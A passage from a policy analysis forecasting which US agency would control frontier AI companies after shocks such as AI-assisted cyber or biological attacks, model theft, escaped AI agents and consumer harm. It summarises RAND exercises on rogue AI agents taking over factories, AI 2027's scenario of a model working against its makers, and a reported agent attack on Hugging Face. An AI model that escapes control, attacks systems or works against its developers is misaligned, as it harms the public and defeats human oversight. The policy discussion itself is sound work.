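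These agencies meet in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Officials can set one up whenever two agencies ask, and must when an attack hits a company whose failure could cause a regional or national catastrophe. Commerce, the only department that has halted a frontier model, has no fixed seat in the group. It belongs to a separate policy committee under the National Security Council, but it leads none of the three jobs and no industry is assigned to it, so it would join the group only if others saw a need for it.

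When President Obama signed the directive, he also had no reason to plan for the maker of a tool that attackers used. The FBI deals with the attacker and CISA with the victim, but an AI developer whose customer crippled a bank is neither attacker nor victim. The directive does not change any agency's legal powers, so the group could not order the developer to do anything.

The directive defines a cyber incident as any event on a network that endangers computers or the systems they control, whether or not a human intended it. An escaped AI agent would therefore qualify.

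It is unclear how closely officials would follow the directive today. Parts of it are out of date. It calls for the White House cybersecurity coordinator to chair the policy committee, but the White House abolished that post in 2018, and Congress later created the national cyber director. The basic division of labor probably survives because it matches what the agencies do anyway. But in March 2026 CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, argued that working relationships should matter more than formal designations in deciding which agency leads with an industry, according to CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up*.

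In an outbreak or a biological attack, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) leads the medical response and the FBI investigates any crime. In a nuclear incident, the lead agency depends on the source of the danger. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission leads for a licensed power plant, while the Departments of Defense and Energy lead for their own weapons. These arrangements began as annexes to the National Response Framework, the government's general disaster plan, and FEMA later attached them to more detailed plans for federal agencies. Trump ordered a review of national preparedness policy in March 2025, so these arrangements may change.

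Presidents also depart from such plans under pressure. In March 2020, less than two months after HHS declared COVID-19 a public health emergency, the White House put FEMA in charge of coordinating the federal response.

The administration has published no comparable plan for AI incidents. The classified annex to Trump's June memorandum may contain one, and Emil Michael's work on incident reporting could lead to one. Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, where companies would exchange warnings about threats. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first such center for a technology rather than an industry, and that it had no start date.

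CISA would have the most to do in the first hours, but its planning has paid little attention to AI. Its strategic plan to 2030 mentions the technology only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). In November, it gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). The administration released its cyber strategy in March 2026 without the action plan that the national cyber director had promised (Congressional Research Service, *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy*).

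### What calling AI critical infrastructure would change

A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. The government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, banking and hospitals, and gives each a lead department. AI is not one of these sectors, but in August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, urged the President to add it.

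According to ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a designation would have these effects:

1. The President would name one agency to coordinate with the AI industry and manage risks to it.
2. That agency would work with companies on security standards and identify the firms that matter most.
3. Spy agencies would study threats to the industry and share what they could.
4. AI companies would have to report serious hacks under a 2022 law on cyber incidents.
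5. The lead agency could coordinate the use of other powers, such as the Defense Production Act, to protect supplies.

The companies would also get free government help, including incident response and threat intelligence. A designation would mainly determine which agency the companies call. It would not let any agency test a model, approve its release or halt it, but after a shock the agency they already call would be better placed to ask Congress for more authority.

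The reporting duty is also limited. The government was still preparing the final rules in September, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The law puts the duty on the organization that suffers the attack, so when OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face last summer, a rule of this kind would have applied to Hugging Face, if to anyone. The designation therefore suits the theft of a model much better than harm that a model does to others.

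When CISA considers adding a sector, its criteria include whether existing rules already manage the risk and whether coordination would help. President Biden did not add space or the bioeconomy when he renewed the list of sectors in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of many sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. ARI replies that no existing regulator matches AI's risks and that AI has distinctive weaknesses, such as poisoned training data and stolen weights. ARI is right about the distinctive weaknesses, but the officials' argument about space also applies to AI, which banks, hospitals and the Pentagon all use.

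Choosing the lead agency would be the hard part. ARI wants CISA to lead because it already manages eight sectors and can work across the rest. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicted a turf war and pointed out that Commerce and the Treasury have been more prominent in AI policy under Trump, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk center, expects companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to get critical infrastructure status eventually, but thinks the 16 existing sectors work too unevenly to be a good model.

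CISA may not need to wait for the President. Homeland Security started a program called ANCHOR-CI in July, and Hayden said it lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. The director could put OpenAI and Anthropic in the information technology sector soon after a shock, without a decision about a seventeenth sector. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* describes CISA's recent shift from whole sectors to the particular systems an enemy is most likely to attack, and adding individual companies would fit that shift. The public might learn little about what followed, because the law on open meetings would not cover some of the program's most important discussions, according to CyberScoop.

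### Simulated crises and forecasts

RAND, a research organization that often works for the Pentagon, has run a series of AI emergency exercises called "Day After". In each one, players spend two hours acting as the cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council and advising the President. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency, starting in spring 2025.

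The players first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents were acting on their own, spreading through the world's computers and taking over factories.

Players spent most of the first half discussing who was responsible. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war, whereas responding to a rogue AI would require China's help. They could not prepare for both, so they looked for steps that would make sense either way, such as isolating suspect data centers. In the second half, they wanted to attack the AI agents and considered options from cutting off one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

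RAND's participants did not settle who should control the AI companies, and RAND had not asked them to. They concluded that the government could not analyze a rogue model quickly enough by itself, because most people with the necessary skills work in the private sector. Some wanted the government to build those skills, and others wanted a standing partnership with the companies. When they needed a list of what to protect, they used Homeland Security's list of critical sectors.

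The exercise is decent evidence about the first week but poor evidence about the following year. Current and former officials filled only 17 of the 50 seats across the four runs, and analysts filled the rest. The government players came from Defense, State, the Treasury, Commerce and the spy agencies. RAND lists no one from Homeland Security or Energy, so the players most likely to defend those departments' claims may have been missing. The staff also gave the players prepared options, and none of the players had to live with the result. Other exercises in the series, such as the one in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), use the same format and share most of these limits.

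*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four coauthors published in April 2025, imagines much more government control. In it, China steals the weights of a leading American model. The White House responds by placing military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. Later a leaked memo reveals that a newer model may be working against its makers, and officials join company executives on an oversight committee. In one of two endings, the government shuts down rival American projects and gives the leading company most of their computers.

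In the story, the White House and the security agencies therefore gain power and exercise it from inside one company. The story draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it is meant as one plausible path and depends on AI improving extremely fast. It also assumes that the government can move rival firms' computers to a favored company, which no current law allows.

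Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made a similar prediction in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028, with the companies working for the Pentagon roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Both works assume a race with China, so they are more relevant to theft by a foreign state than to a chatbot that harms children.

Prediction markets are not much help. A market on whether Congress will create an AI agency by some date could correctly resolve "no" even if Commerce gained all the important powers. A useful market would have to specify the kind of shock, the power at stake and the date, and few people would trade in one that depended on a disaster happening first. Hayden's and Kolasky's predictions are more relevant because both men did this work at Homeland Security, but both have since moved to private companies,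 and neither predicted who would regulate the models themselves.

### Five forecasts

For each kind of shock, the third column of the table lists the agency likely to hold the main new or expanded power over AI companies in January 2028, assuming the shock happens in January 2027. The percentages are rough judgments of each agency's chance of holding that power, since there is no record of AI disasters from which to calculate them.

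| Shock | First responders | Likely owner a year later | Form of control | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on banks or the power grid | FBI and CISA, with the Treasury or Energy | Commerce, using NSA tests | Approving releases, with halts in reserve | 55 percent |
| AI-assisted biological attack | HHS and FBI | Commerce, using Energy's laboratories | Approving releases | 40 percent |
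| Theft of a leading model by a foreign state | FBI and NSA | Defense, mainly through the NSA | Security standards and audits | 50 percent |
| AI agents escaping their developer's control | The developer, then CISA and FBI | Commerce | Halts | 45 percent |
| Widespread harm to consumers | FTC and state attorneys general | FTC | Audits | 70 percent |

### A cyberattack at three days, six months and two years

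Suppose that on January 11, 2027, hackers freeze payments at several regional banks and cut power to parts of two states for four days. People die when backup generators fail. Investigators find signs that the attackers used a frontier AI model to identify security flaws and write the code.

By Thursday, January 14, the coordination group would be meeting. The FBI would be hunting the attackers, CISA would be helping the banks and utilities, and Jay Clayton's intelligence office would be gathering evidence on who sent the attackers. Clayton would be in a strong position because he would have a formal role in the response and would still chair the Super Intelligence Force. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would speak for the banks, with a clearer official role than he had in June 2026. Energy would have more power than usual because a 2015 law lets its secretary give emergency orders to utilities,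 though not to AI companies, after the President declares a grid emergency.

CISA would be struggling. Montgomery (2026) told a House subcommittee in April that Congress had left the agency operating at less than half its capacity. McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, reported that CISA had scaled back its help to operators of essential services. Trump's nominee to lead it, the Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio, did not have a Senate hearing until November 19. Victims might well turn to private security firms first, and the White House might send NSA staff to fill the gaps.

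What happened to the AI model would depend on whether officials knew which one it was. In June, Amazon told them which model was involved. After a real attack, the quickest evidence would probably come from the AI companies, which could search their records for the attackers' accounts. If those records pointed to an American model, there is perhaps a two-in-three chance that Commerce would send its maker an is-informed letter within the three days, because Lutnick has done it before and the President would want to be seen to act.

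The letter could also harm the banks, since their own defenders might be using the same model. Commerce could exempt them, as it did for trusted partners on June 26, but that exemption took two weeks. If the attackers had used a model that anyone can download, such as the Chinese GLM-5.3, Commerce could not halt access to it.

By July 2027 the response would be over and the debate about prevention would be well under way. Trump would probably have extended the task force beyond February 12. CISA would have more money but few more staff, because hiring people with security clearances is slow. Bank regulators and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves security standards for the grid, would be tightening the rules for banks and utilities. These rules for the victims of the attack would be more binding than any that applied to AI companies by then.

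The most likely arrangement for the companies in July is a stricter version of the one in December 2026. They would submit new models to the NSA's hacking tests before release, and Commerce would threaten to require a license from any company that refused. In effect, the government would be approving releases without a law that clearly allows it. A judge might have ruled on the halt by then, and a loss in court would push the White House to ask Congress for the power.

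By January 2028 Congress would have had one annual defense bill in which to grant an agency authority over frontier AI. Commerce is most likely to receive it, at about 55 percent, because it would have been signing the orders for a year. Homeland Security is next at about 20 percent. It would argue that the damage happened on networks it protects, and security shocks have helped security agencies before. The NSA or the rest of the Defense Department has about 15 percent, and the remaining 10 percent or so is split between a new agency and no agency.

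Commerce's chance of leading would fall sharply, perhaps to one in three, if its reviewers had cleared the model a few weeks before the attack. The NSA would share the blame because its director sets the hacking threshold, but its part in the review would be classified, so a committee could more easily call Commerce's reviewers to testify.

Two years after the attack, on January 11, 2029, a new president would be nine days from taking office. Congress would have had two defense bills in which to act, so the basic power over AI releases would probably rest on a statute by then. That statute and the new rules for banks and utilities would survive the change of president, but the task force and any review based on an executive order would survive only if the next president wanted them. Commerce would still be the most likely owner, at about 45 percent. The figure is lower mainly because Congress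 would have had time in two years, but probably not in one, to pass a reorganization as large as the one that created Homeland Security.

### An AI-assisted biological attack

After a biological attack, HHS would treat the sick and the FBI would look for the attackers, but neither could quickly tell whether AI had helped. After someone mailed anthrax to news organizations and senators in 2001, the FBI needed almost seven years to name its suspect. An AI company might find incriminating conversations in its records much sooner. If it did not, the White House might have to decide what to do about AI with little evidence.

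Commerce could halt the model identified in the records, but CAISI would need help to show whether another model was safer. The Energy Department's secure laboratories, which employ biologists, are the obvious source of that help. The NSA's threshold would not be useful here because it measures only hacking.

The forecast is the least certain of the five because the new controls might not fall mainly on AI. Congress could instead regulate companies that make DNA to order or laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and HHS would be the natural agency for both. RAND's biological exercise supports this view. In the exercise, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), players wanted three things that Commerce does not do today: better tracking of how dangerous abilities spread, earlier warning of outbreaks and stronger counterintelligence.

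### Theft of a leading model

When model weights are stolen, the AI company is the victim, so the 2016 directive fits well. The FBI would investigate, CISA would offer help, and the spy agencies would try to learn which government had the weights and what it was doing with them. The public might not hear of the theft for months. If officials kept it secret, the reaction would be confined to the White House and the intelligence committees, and Congress as a whole would have little part in the first decisions.

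After the theft of a frontier model, the government would want to prevent another theft, since a halt would be pointless once the thief had the model. Trump's June memorandum already assigns that work to Defense, Energy and the spy agencies. They would probably demand guarded buildings, checks on staff and limits on who can reach the weights.

The NSA knows the most about this kind of attacker, and Defense can impose the terms through its contracts. A company that refused could lose its military business, as Anthropic did, but it could still sell to everyone else. The 50 percent therefore covers standards imposed through contracts as well as those Congress writes into law. *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner both expect the government to move inside the companies after an event like this. The companies could agree to that, and it would be more likely if officials believed a war over Taiwan was close,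 but no current statute would compel it.

### AI agents that escape

The government has already faced a mild version of this shock. It asked for faster reports and opened an FTC investigation, but nobody halted a model. In a serious version, agents would escape, keep running on other people's computers and hurt someone.

The developer would respond first, whatever the plan said, because it would know the model best and might be the only one able to recognize the agents' activity. But an order to the developer would not stop copies already running elsewhere. Officials would also have to persuade cloud companies to shut down particular machines. They would then have to help thousands of network owners search for the remaining copies, which is CISA's job and the part RAND's players doubted the government could do.

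CISA currently has little standing in the AI debate. Geller (2026) found in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the White House had left the agency out of public discussions of the force. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, told reporters that CISA lacked the "bench strength" to take part in planning for AI-driven hacking, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). A successful cleanup after an incident would quickly improve its standing. Lawmakers could also reintroduce an existing bill to give Homeland Security a kill switch.

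Commerce is still slightly more likely to get the power, because deciding whether a repaired model is safe to restart takes the kind of skill that CAISI has. The forecast gives Commerce a 45 percent chance and Homeland Security about 25 percent. The outcome may depend on which of them the public saw working on the problem. A visible failure by CISA would hurt Homeland Security's case, and Commerce's case would also be hurt if CAISI had tested the model and missed the danger.

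### Widespread harm to consumers

No emergency plan covers a chatbot that encourages children to hurt themselves or an AI financial assistant that loses its users' savings. These harms would build up over months, and lawyers, journalists and state attorneys general would probably notice them before any federal agency did. They might never alarm the President enough to count as a shock.

If a chatbot incident led to federal action, the FTC would have few rivals for the lead role. It already has the legal power to act, and its chairman helps lead the task force. There is also a precedent from 1998, when Congress passed a law on children's privacy online and left the FTC to write and enforce the rules. A similar law for chatbots would probably require age checks, outside audits and reports of serious injuries.

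The security agencies would have no interest in leading, and Commerce has no experience protecting consumers. The main uncertainty is which kind of product would cause the harm. If the harm came from medical advice, the Food and Drug Administration could claim the lead, because it already regulates some health software as medical devices.
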